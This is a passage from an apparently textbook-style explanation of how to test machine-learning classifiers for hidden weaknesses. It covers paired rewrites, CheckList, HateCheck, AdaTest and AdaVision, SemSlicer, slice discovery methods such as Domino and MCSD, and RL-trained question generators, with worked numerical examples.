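Pairing makes the estimate more precise. If the company had tested 200 formal messages and 200 unrelated informal ones, and had got the same two accuracies, the interval for the drop would run from about 3 to 15 points. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about 260 messages in each set, so the company would have to collect and label 520 messages instead of 200. Pairing helps because some messages are hard in any style. The classifier got six messages wrong in both versions, whereas it would have got only about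 two wrong in both if the two results were unrelated. Pairing helps more when more of the errors overlap. If 18 messages had gone from right to wrong and none the other way, the drop would still be 9 points, but the interval would narrow to between 5 and 13.

Separate sets of formal and informal messages could also differ in topic or difficulty, and collecting more messages would not remove that difference. Pairing each message with a rewritten version does remove it, but only one version in each pair has been rewritten, which could itself affect accuracy. The company can check for this by having the same person rewrite the messages in new formal wording. If accuracy falls by 3 points on those versions, only about 6 of the 9 points are due to informality.

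### Three kinds of test in CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this kind of testing from software engineering. Their method, CheckList, gives the tester a grid. The rows are abilities that most language tasks need, such as coping with typos, recognising names and understanding negation. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses short, simple inputs with known answers. A template such as "I {didn't} {love} the {food}", with several options for each bracket, produces hundreds of sentences that a sentiment classifier should label negative.
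- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the output alone, such as turning "thanks" into "thakns" in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output a known way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs, so they can run on real messages that nobody has labelled. In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran all three types of test on the sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold to other companies. The table gives the share of cases that each classifier failed.

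| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Random web address or user name added | Invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Place name replaced by another | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Negative phrase added | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor.") | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
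| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | Minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

Negation caused far more failures than typos, and a stray web address caused more than a misspelling. These classifiers are long out of date, but the figures show that programs vendors advertised for the same use can perform differently under narrow conditions.

The failure rate on an invariance test counts predictions that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so it can be higher than the loss of accuracy. The classifier in the paired example would fail on 30 of 200 messages, or 15%, although its accuracy fell by only 9 points. CheckList counts a change as a failure only if the predicted probability also moves by more than 0.1. A model that gives the same answer to everything would pass every invariance test, so these tests are useful only alongside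 tests with known correct answers.

A model can score well on a condition in an existing test set and still fail on a narrower form of that condition. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two research models trained on film reviews. On sentences with a negation in the models' usual test set, BERT scored 91.5% and RoBERTa 93.9%. But when neutral words came between the negation and the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%.

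Much of CheckList's value seems to come from its list of abilities. In a two-hour study, 18 people with some experience of language software tested a model that judges whether two questions mean the same. The six who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs each that they considered worth fixing. The six given the list found 5.5, and the six given both the list and the template software found 6.2. Templates raised the number of cases in each test from 5 to 198 but hardly raised the number of bugs found, which suggests that thinking of a condition is harder than writing examples of it. The Microsoft team responsible for the commercial classifier already had its own test set for negation, but still found many previously unknown bugs in a five-hour session.

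### HateCheck and cases with the opposite answer

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a more specialised set of 29 tests for programs that detect hate speech, shows how much care it can take to establish the correct answers. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate. They produced 3,901 short cases, most of them from templates, and had five trained annotators label each one. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. Röttger and colleagues removed the other 22, along with every case from the same templates, which left 3,728. They also avoided subjects such as humour, on which people disagree about what is hateful, so HateCheck covers only clear cases.

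Five of the tests cover altered spelling. Perspective, a widely used moderation program from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught 98.6% of plain statements of hatred such as "I hate [group]". It caught 88.7% of hateful messages with two letters swapped, 74.0% of those with spaces inside words and 68.2% of those with digits in place of letters. The tests do not pair each misspelled message with a correct copy, so these gaps only approximate the effect of the altered spelling. Digits and added spaces are common ways to evade a filter, and the tests don't measure how Perspective would handle ordinary users' careless typing.

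Eleven of the 29 tests contain harmless messages that resemble hateful ones, and they reveal errors that would not show up if only hateful messages were tested. Perspective correctly labelled only 3.8% of sentences like "No [group] deserves to die" as harmless. SiftNinja, another program, got every sentence like "I love [group]" right, but only because it labelled nearly everything harmless, and it caught just 9.0% of the hateful messages. A test of informal writing likewise needs both complaints and other messages. If all the informal messages are complaints, a classifier that treats slang as a sign of complaint will get a perfect score.

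Röttger and colleagues warn that a good test result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. A filter that passes the swapped-letter test may still fail on other misspellings. Tests may also need changes for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages and had to adapt the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, which don't use the Latin alphabet.

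### Letting a language model propose tests

Templates cover only the wordings their writer thinks of. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, a tool that uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to help a person write tests. The person picks a topic and supplies a few example tests. GPT-3 reads about seven of them and writes 25 to 150 more. AdaTest runs the new tests on the model under test and lists first those that failed or came closest to failing. The person keeps the valid ones, which become examples for the next round.

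The person is needed because some proposed tests have the wrong expected answer. For instance, GPT-3 suggested that a classifier should not label "I'm tired of being silenced" as negative. The person's choices also steer the search towards failures. One user began with "This is not good", which Microsoft's sentiment classifier rated 0% likely to be positive. Three rounds later, the user had reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it rated 94% likely to be positive.

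Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people with no technical background found about ten times as many with AdaTest as they did by typing their own sentences into a simpler tool. They always used the simpler tool first, so practice may explain some of that gain, but probably not all of it.

The failures found with AdaTest are a poor guide to how often a model fails, because the tool is designed to find them. CheckList had reported a failure rate of 4% for Microsoft's classifier on a test that included clear praise, yet AdaTest users quickly found that it labelled "I really like this place" neutral. Both results can be true. A search shows that failures exist and what they look like, but estimating their rate requires a fresh sample of inputs that were not chosen because the model fails on them.

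Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, included that further step in their study of AdaVision, a similar tool for images. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP, an encoder that matches pictures with captions, finds suitable photographs in a collection of five billion. The user marks each photograph as a pass or a fail for the tested model, or as off-topic. The next search combines the description with the features of the failed pictures, so it returns more like them. In a study, 40 users found nearly twice as many failures this way as by searching with the description alone. They discovered, for example, that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

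Gao and colleagues then searched again using the descriptions that users had settled on, skipped the pictures that users had already seen, and checked the first 50 that fitted each description. ViT-H/14, a large network that scored 88.4% on ImageNet, failed on 28.5% of these pictures. It failed on 1.3% of pictures found with a plain description such as "a photo of a banana".

Retraining the network on 600 of the discovered pictures raised its accuracy on new pictures of the same kinds from 72.6% to 91.2%, without lowering its ImageNet score. Retraining it on 600 ordinary photographs of the same objects instead raised that accuracy on the new pictures to 82.5%, so about half of the improvement did not depend on finding the weakness first.

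AdaVision may be less suitable for unusual camera angles because it uses CLIP to select pictures, and Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that CLIP recognises objects less well from rare views. A search for "a chair seen from below" could therefore miss the photographs that are hardest to recognise. Gao and colleagues note that CLIP's searches get worse as descriptions become more complicated.

Later tools put more emphasis on whether a test is valid. The version of AdaTest in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) lets the user answer "Not sure" when judging an output. *AdaT²* (2026), which writes tests for customer-service agents in areas such as banking and air travel, uses the number of valid tests it produces as one of its main measures.

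### Picking out inputs that already exist

A company with a large set of labelled messages may not need to write new ones. It can select those that match the suspected condition and compare the model's accuracy on them with its overall accuracy. Selecting messages by a simple property such as length is easy, but selecting them by meaning is harder. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a search for the word "location" found only 5.9% of the hotel reviews that discussed a hotel's location. A longer list of search terms, written after inspecting many of the reviews, still found only 65%.

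The tool SemSlicer uses language models to select the texts that meet a given condition. The user names the condition, and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?". A large model can label eight examples to guide a smaller, cheaper model, which then answers the question for every text in the collection. Selecting from 6,000 online comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per condition, compared with an estimated $432 for paid workers.

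Yang, Hong and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 conditions for which earlier labels showed which texts met each condition. Its selections had an average F1 of 71.6% in the best fully automatic setup and 75.9% when a person helped to write the question. The researchers also checked 40 comments that had counted as errors because SemSlicer had selected them and the earlier labels had not, and judged that 24 did meet the condition.

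Imperfect selection can still reveal a weakness. The models under test did significantly worse than average on 7 of the 26 conditions, and the automatic setup identified all seven with one false alarm. If a classifier gets 60% of informal messages right and 97% of formal ones, and a quarter of the messages selected as informal are really formal, its measured accuracy on the selection is the weighted sum 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 97, or about 69%. That is too high but still far below the classifier's average. Selection errors like these could hide a small gap.

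All 26 conditions concern what a text is about, such as a religion or a type of product. Informal writing is a matter of style, so the tool's standard question, "Is the text related to slang?", could pick out formal articles about slang. The user would have to ask how the text is written, and the F1 scores do not measure how well that would work. Wording also mattered when a researcher tried SemSlicer on their own data. They asked for texts about gender, received many that merely contained words like "she", and realised that they had wanted texts about power imbalances.

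Selected informal messages are real, but they don't come with formal versions that say the same thing. They may come from younger customers or concern different products, so lower accuracy on them doesn't prove that the informal style causes the errors.

### Where the test inputs come from

Each source of test inputs gives up some realism or some control.

| Source | What the tester can hold fixed | How the correct answer is known | Main risk |
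|---|---|---|---|
| Written templates | Everything except the chosen words | The template fixes it | Stiff, repetitive sentences |
| Rewriting by a language model | The meaning, if the rewriting is faithful | It carries over from the original, after a check | The model's informal style differs from people's |
| 3D rendering | The object, background and lighting | The 3D model fixes it | Artificial-looking pictures and poses that rarely occur |
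| Newly collected real inputs | Little, unless someone records the same thing twice | Someone has to label each input | Several conditions change at once |

Artificial inputs may exaggerate failures, and some results described earlier support this objection. The all-lower-case newswire that Derczynski and colleagues used was a far harsher test than real tweets, in which most names keep their capitals. Image recognisers also lost far more accuracy on rendered objects than on photographs that people took while walking round real objects.

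When language models write in an informal style, they often exaggerate the features of people's informal writing. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) compared 11,000 real tweets with tweets by GPT-4o on the same subjects. One of their prompts asked for a "casual, social media style". They then trained GPT-4o further on other real tweets and repeated the comparison. The figures below run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every model-written tweet had more of the feature than every human one, and 0 means no overall difference.

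| Feature | GPT-4o, prompted | GPT-4o, after training on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Links | −0.38 | −0.07 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |

A company that tested its classifier on the prompted tweets would partly be testing how well it handles emojis. The extra training removed most of the differences, using at most 2,000 tweets and $26 per model. People shown a mixture of real tweets and tweets from the retrained GPT-4o could tell them apart only 54% of the time, little better than guessing.

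Studies of other kinds of informal text have found similar results. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) also found that models with extra training wrote text closer to real social media posts than models given only a prompt. According to *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025), GPT-4o tends to invent slang with complicated word forms and new meanings. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) reports that a classifier could tell Reddit posts from those on Moltbook, a site where language-model agents write the posts, with an F1 of 0.88, though the two sites may also differ in subject.

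Differences like these may instead make a test too easy. A language model's informal writing may be more regular than a person's, and so easier to read. Mishra and colleagues' two smaller models, for instance, did much worse on real medical questions from Reddit than on rewritten ones. Artificial examples can also be unhelpful for reasons unrelated to difficulty. SemSlicer's average F1 fell from 71.6% to 68.9% when a language model wrote some of the examples in its instructions, and Yang, Hong and colleagues suspect the invented examples were too unrealistic.

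The usual reply to the objection is that only artificial changes isolate one factor. Miller and colleagues' Reddit passages differed from Wikipedia in both topic and style, and more Reddit data could not separate the two. Lower-casing the newswire changed only the capitals, so it showed that the name-finding program depended on them. This justifies using artificial tests to find a cause, but their failure rates don't predict the rates customers will see. To predict those, the tester has to measure how common and how strong the condition is in real messages, or test on real messages.

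Some designs combine real inputs with controlled changes. CheckList's invariance tests make small artificial changes to real tweets, so most of each message stays authentic. For photographs, a tester can record the same object with two cameras, as Huang and colleagues did with their robot.

For text, the company in the paired example could take real informal messages from customers and have someone rewrite them formally, so that only the formal versions are artificial. But the rewriter might also remove ambiguity. Rewriting "daves beats r sick" as "Dave's music is excellent" settles what "sick" means, so the measured drop in accuracy would include the difficulty of working that out. Having people label the original messages too would show how often human readers also found the meaning unclear.

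## Searching for weaknesses nobody suspected

The tests in the last section each check for a weakness that somebody already suspects, such as poor accuracy on slang, so they can't find weaknesses that nobody has thought of. To find those, researchers look for what the inputs that a model gets wrong have in common. People can do this by eye, and algorithms can do part of the work.

### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

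In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects disease in chest X-rays. Its data came from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 conditions, and its AUROC for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then marked which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

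The network had apparently learned to detect the drain, a shortcut like the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays. It therefore did better on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem than on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected the treated patients.

This is an example of the hidden stratification that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues defined, in which a model does badly on a subset that nobody has labelled. A hospital can compare a model's accuracy by age or sex because it records both, but the X-ray collection had no labels for chest drains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), another medical imaging study, notes that the failures that matter to patients do not always correspond to the information developers have.

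An expert can look for hidden subsets by listing in advance every subset that might matter and labelling the test data accordingly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a network that detects hip fractures. The network had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of subtle fractures. Cervical fractures were 81 of the 643 fractures but about seven of the 12 that the network missed. This method finds only the subsets that the expert thinks to list.

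Looking through the errors, as the radiologist did, doesn't require a list of suspected weaknesses, but it depends on what the reviewer notices. A rare subset may also produce too few errors to stand out.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried k-means clustering, a simple algorithm that groups similar items. They applied it to the features that each network had computed for the test images of one class, then compared the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the X-rays in the high-error group showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A doctor comparing the two groups would probably notice the difference. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the algorithm didn't separate the subsets. The network did much better on images with metal implants (an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for all abnormal images), but implants were about equally common in the two groups, at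 29% and 26%.

Clustering can separate inputs only by differences that the features capture. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes networks to ignore variation that doesn't affect the label, such as differences in how an image was taken. Clustering on a network's own features may therefore be a poor way to find weaknesses related to such variation.

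### What a slice discovery algorithm looks for

Slice discovery is the automatic search for conditions in which a model does worse than its average. Let f be the model, X an input, Y its right answer and ℓ the loss. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, define the task as finding a subset S of the inputs for which

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) given S] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε

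where E is an average and ε is a margin that the user sets. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both averages are error rates. The message classifier described earlier had an error rate of 40% on informal messages and 4.85% overall, so informal messages would qualify with a margin of 10 points.

The inequality alone is not enough, because the set of all the model's errors satisfies it, with an error rate of 100%, but is uninformative. The definition therefore also requires the subset to be as coherent as possible, meaning its members share something a person could describe. The algorithm needs labelled inputs that were not used in training, because large networks make too few errors on their training data.

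### Domino, step by step

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present a method with three steps: embed, slice and describe. It needs a model's outputs but no access to its inner workings. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose a recogniser decides whether a photograph contains furniture, and someone runs it on 100 labelled photographs:

- 50 show furniture at eye level, and the recogniser gets 49 right
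- 10 show furniture from above, and it gets 2 right
- 40 show no furniture, and it gets 39 right

Its accuracy is 90%. Nobody has recorded the camera angle, so the user doesn't know that these three groups exist.

In the first step, an encoder such as CLIP turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called its features or embedding. Similar pictures get similar embeddings, and CLIP can also compute embeddings for phrases. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no simple meaning. Suppose here that there are only two, one that rises with the height of the camera and one that rises when the picture contains furniture.

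In the second step, the algorithm fits a mixture model, which assumes that the photographs come from a few hidden clusters. Each cluster has a size, a centre and spread in the embedding, a typical mix of right answers and a typical mix of the recogniser's answers. The algorithm alternates between estimating which cluster each photograph belongs to and updating the clusters to fit. It tries to maximise this quantity, summed over all the photographs:

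log Σⱼ pⱼ × Nⱼ(z) × Pⱼ(y)^γ × Pⱼ(ŷ)^γ

pⱼ is cluster j's share of the photographs, and Nⱼ(z) measures how well the embedding z fits that cluster. Pⱼ(y) and Pⱼ(ŷ) are the frequencies of the right answer y and the recogniser's answer ŷ in the cluster. A larger γ gives the answers more influence relative to the picture's appearance.

Suppose that partway through, the clusters look like this:

| Cluster | Share of photographs | Centre, camera height | Right answer is "furniture" | Recogniser answers "furniture" |
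|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 98% |
| B | 0.10 | 2 | 100% | 20% |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 0% | 2.5% |

Take a photograph of a chair with a camera height of 0.8, which the recogniser wrongly labelled "no furniture". Cluster C is impossible, because none of its photographs contain furniture. If each cluster has a spread of 1, the fit to A is e^(−0.8²/2) = 0.73 and the fit to B is e^(−1.2²/2) = 0.49. Going by appearance and cluster size alone, the photograph has an 88% chance of belonging to A. With γ = 1, the recogniser's answer counts too:

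A: 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.02 = 0.007

B: 0.10 × 0.49 × 0.80 = 0.039

The photograph now has an 84% chance of belonging to B. Taking the errors into account therefore groups similar-looking failures together. Domino then selects the clusters where the recogniser's answers differ most from the correct ones, in this case B.

The third step describes the cluster in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, in this case all photographs with furniture. Without the subtraction, the best-fitting phrase might be "furniture". The difference mostly reflects camera height, so "objects seen from above" should fit best among the thousands of candidate phrases. If that phrase isn't among the candidates, Domino will return a different one.

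### Testing the search on planted weaknesses

To measure how often slice discovery works, Eyuboglu and colleagues needed models whose weaknesses they already knew. They built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and planted three kinds of weakness in the data:

- Rare slices. A subclass made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- Correlated slices. The answer was correlated with some other attribute, as pneumothorax was with chest drains.
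- Badly labelled slices. Between 1% and 30% of the labels in a subclass were wrong.

They trained a model on each dataset and kept the case if accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted slice. Since a trained model may have other weaknesses, they also simulated models whose remaining errors were random.

Domino found 36% of the planted slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, although every slice matched a category that people had already defined. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like this can give developers a false sense of security.

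The choice of embedding made a large difference to precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the planted one. On trained models for photographs, embeddings from CLIP or another general-purpose image network scored nearly 15 points higher than the tested model's own features. The gap was much smaller for correlated slices, probably because a model that relies on a cue must represent it. This fits the warning about using a network's own features to search for things it has learned to ignore.

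On correlated slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model did worse than a baseline that grouped examples by the right answer and the tested model's answer. When describing slices in words, Domino ranked the planted slice's name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of the photograph cases, depending on the kind of slice.

### What people conclude from a slice

The belief a developer forms about a model from a slice may be wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The model was an image recogniser trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the researchers planted no weaknesses in it. For each of five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they used only photographs that contained that object, so an error meant that the model had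 missed it.

The study used 60 slices, 20 from each of three methods. Two of the methods were Domino and PlaneSpot, which clusters the tested model's own features together with its confidence. The third, a baseline, picked the model's errors at random to imitate a developer scrolling through mistakes. Each student saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, students looked at up to 20 photographs with the errors outlined in red, described one group on which they thought the model did badly, and marked the photographs that fitted their description.

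To check the 180 descriptions, Johnson and colleagues searched the test set for photographs that matched each one, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. They used CLIP to find candidates and confirmed up to 40 per description by hand. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on photographs of the same kind of object. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the descriptions and left out the rest.

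The photographs that CLIP finds may not be typical. For broccoli, the model correctly identified 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest, but only 58% of all broccoli photographs. In the main check, Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each group with other photographs that CLIP had ranked highly. They repeated the analysis twice, first comparing each group with every photograph of the object, then doing the same while also changing how CLIP searched.

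| Result | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions, main check | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Correct, compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Correct, different CLIP search as well | 48% | 67% | 89% |
| Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Domino beat the random errors by a statistically significant margin in all three checks, while PlaneSpot's advantage was not significant in any. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the percentages, which depend heavily on how the researchers found the matching photographs. Students who saw only random errors were still right about a third of the time in the main check, so reading through mistakes has some value.

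Students were no more likely to form a correct belief when a slice looked coherent. Among the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions from Domino and PlaneSpot. Three students saw each slice, and they often disagreed. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms, including one where they all wrote that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they wrote three different descriptions.

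Experts on the pictures, such as radiologists, might do better than these students. The five kinds of object were also easy to recognise, and subtler differences could be harder to describe.

### Failing on the examples but not on the condition

A coherent slice can mislead because the algorithm chose its members partly based on the model's errors. Suppose a collection has 200 photographs of mugs seen from above and the model gets 180 of them right, the same 90% as for mugs in general. A slice discovery algorithm could pick 20 of the 200, including 15 of the errors. All 20 show a mug from above, and the model's accuracy on them is 25%. Anyone looking only at this slice would wrongly conclude that the model fails on mugs seen from above.

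Domino's mixture model can make a recogniser look less accurate on a group of inputs than it really is. In the furniture example, the recogniser got two of the photographs from above right. If their camera height is 2, they sit exactly at the centre of cluster B, but the same calculation gives each of them a 77% chance of belonging to A, because right answers are much more common in A. The next round of fitting therefore makes the recogniser's accuracy in cluster B look lower than its real accuracy on photographs from above.

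The remedy is to treat the description as a suspicion and test it on inputs chosen without regard to whether the model gets them wrong, as in the tests for a named condition. Otherwise, a company could waste money collecting thousands of photographs to fix a weakness that doesn't exist. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also look for counterexamples, meaning inputs that fit the description but that the model gets right. Separately, a search through many candidate slices will find some that look weak only by chance.

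### Tighter groups

Domino encourages coherence only indirectly, through its clusters. Yu and colleagues measure coherence directly with a method called MCSD. It connects each input to its nearest neighbours in the embedding, and a slice is compact if many of these connections run between its own members. Let lᵢ be the model's loss on input i, and let qᵢⱼ be 1 if input j is among the nearest neighbours of input i and 0 otherwise. MCSD gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

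Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

while limiting the total weight, so that the slice can't exceed a set share of the data. The first sum favours inputs with high losses and the second favours inputs that are close together, with λ setting the balance.

On 886 test cases from Domino's benchmark, MCSD had higher precision at 10 than Domino on correlated slices (47.4% against 36.2%), rare slices (61.1% against 52.5%) and badly labelled slices (60.6% against 51.7%). Because MCSD needs only a loss for each input, it also works for tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues applied it to a program that locates pedestrians in driving scenes, and the images they sampled from the slice it found were all taken at night. The program's average precision was 53.8% on that slice and 71.4% overall.

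For a model that detects illness in chest X-rays, the sampled images from MCSD's slice of healthy patients all showed the body from the left side. The model was right on 63.3% of the slice, compared with 91.0% of all healthy patients. MCSD tends to select images with high losses, so the model may do better than 63.3% on side views in general.

### Asking a person about a few examples

Another approach lets a person guide the grouping. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used online comments labelled for toxicity. They trained a small classifier on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a comment belonged to a given group, or slice. They then repeatedly obtained labels for the comments the classifier was least sure about and trained it on them.

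With 250 labelled comments out of 12,504, it correctly decided 85.8% of the time whether a comment belonged to a slice based on readers' reactions of disagreement. Slices about identity, such as comments mentioning women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in them share obvious words. Results for some slices based on readers' reactions barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

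These results are preliminary. The 85.8% is the best score from several set-ups, and accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice is, as with the spam filter that let everything through. The slices were also categories that people had already defined, so the experiment measures how much effort a person needs to map out a slice after spotting a few members of it, not whether the method would find a new weakness.

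### Proposing weaknesses before looking at the errors

Object detectors need a different approach because one photograph can contain many objects. A detector may find nine cars and miss a bicycle behind a person, and a method that groups whole photographs would put the missed bicycle in the same group as the cars. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual order. It first uses a language model to propose possible weaknesses, then checks each one against individual objects.

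Some of the proposals come from the language model's general knowledge, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". Others come from descriptions of objects in the actual photographs, which can reveal habits of that particular collection. A vision-language model then looks at every object and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits each proposal. Using the raw scores z that the model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no", the formula is

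fit = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

GH-ESD keeps a proposal only if the detector makes errors more often on objects that fit the proposal better. This partly avoids the problem in Johnson and colleagues' study, because GH-ESD also scores the objects that the detector got right.

To test GH-ESD, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran four object detectors on over 12,000 photographs. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors and defined 21 kinds of detection failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these failures and of a similar set for image segmentation. Precision at 10 was 0.73 for GH-ESD and 0.63 for HiBug2, an earlier method that searches combinations of simple tags such as "bicycle" and "partly hidden". GH-ESD proposed 102 slices and HiBug2 proposed 3,666. A language model compared the slices with the experts' list and rated 74% of GH-ESD's and 36% of HiBug2's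 as relevant. Tags are poorly suited to describing relations between objects, as in "a dumpster that looks like a truck".

The test was easier than a real search, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced the detectors' outputs with correct ones for every object outside the defined failures. In practice, detectors would also make random mistakes and have other weaknesses. GH-ESD also relied mostly on the language model's general knowledge. Its precision at 10 was 0.62 using only proposals from that knowledge and 0.21 using only proposals drawn from the photographs, so it may be better at confirming familiar kinds of difficulty than at finding surprising ones.

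The discovered weaknesses were useful for retraining. Retraining with more weight on photographs of bicycles partly hidden by people raised a detector's average precision on bicycles to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary retraining on bicycle photographs.

### Tracing errors to concepts

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, so they may not describe what the tested model relied on. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake" for a bird photograph, and then chooses a label using only those predictions. When the label is wrong, the researchers can change one concept at a time and see whether the label changes.

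CB-SLICE selects the concepts that most influence a network's wrong answers, groups the errors by the network's predictions for those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that best define it. On Waterbirds, precision at 10 was 0.83 for CB-SLICE and 0.62 for Domino applied to the same network. On CelebA, the scores were 0.84 and 0.64.

It also found a failure that nobody had planted. In a task that involved adding two handwritten digits, the network often read a 3 on the right as a 2, so it answered 5 when the sum was 6. In other slices the network predicted every important concept correctly but still chose the wrong label, because that combination of concepts was rare in training. Fixing the digit error requires more varied pictures of 3s, while fixing the wrong labels requires more examples of the rare combination.

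CB-SLICE's weakness is that someone has to supply the concepts, and these must cover whatever causes the failures. Waterbirds came with 112 labels for parts of birds. If the list has no concept for the camera's position, CB-SLICE can't identify "seen from below" as the cause.

Published scores for slice discovery also vary considerably with the set-up. On Waterbirds, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a precision at 10 of 1.00 for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 on an ordinary network. Konforti and colleagues drew their search data from the training set, where waterbirds on land are very rare, because the standard validation set doesn't have the misleading link between bird and background. That may explain much of the difference, and a developer's own data is more likely to resemble this harder set-up.

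### Training a model to ask difficult questions

The methods so far group errors on a fixed set of labelled inputs. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, instead train a model to write new questions that another model will get wrong. They use three vision-language models. The questioner looks at a photograph and writes several questions, the model under test answers them, and a verifier judges whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Only the questioner learns, through reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward. Its reward for a question is

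reward = D × V × (1 − C) − (1 − V)

where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 for an invalid one, C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and D measures how much the question differs from earlier successful ones. A valid question with D = 0.8 earns 0.8 if the model gets it wrong and nothing if the model gets it right, while an invalid question costs 1. Without D, the questioner could find one weakness, such as counting, and keep asking about it.

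Jain and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from COCO and tested models with three to eight billion parameters. Before any training, a three-billion-parameter questioner wrote valid questions that a model of the same size answered wrongly 32.2% of the time. Training the questioner on questions from existing collections of known failures raised this to 37.0%. These rates are the baselines for reinforcement learning. Like the failures found with AdaTest, they are weak evidence of how often the model fails on ordinary questions.

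The method doesn't need labelled photographs, but it depends on the models that judge the answers. For the reported rates, Jain and colleagues used a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with people only 75% of the time on whether an answer was wrong, so some of the counted failures may be correct answers. The verifier used in training comes from the same Qwen family as the models under test, so it may share their weaknesses. If both misjudge which way a sofa is facing, the questioner gets no reward for asking about it and will learn to ask about something else.

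### What these searches need

Every method needs a source of correct answers, either labels or a second model. Labels for recent inputs are often late or missing, so a company may be able to search only its older data.

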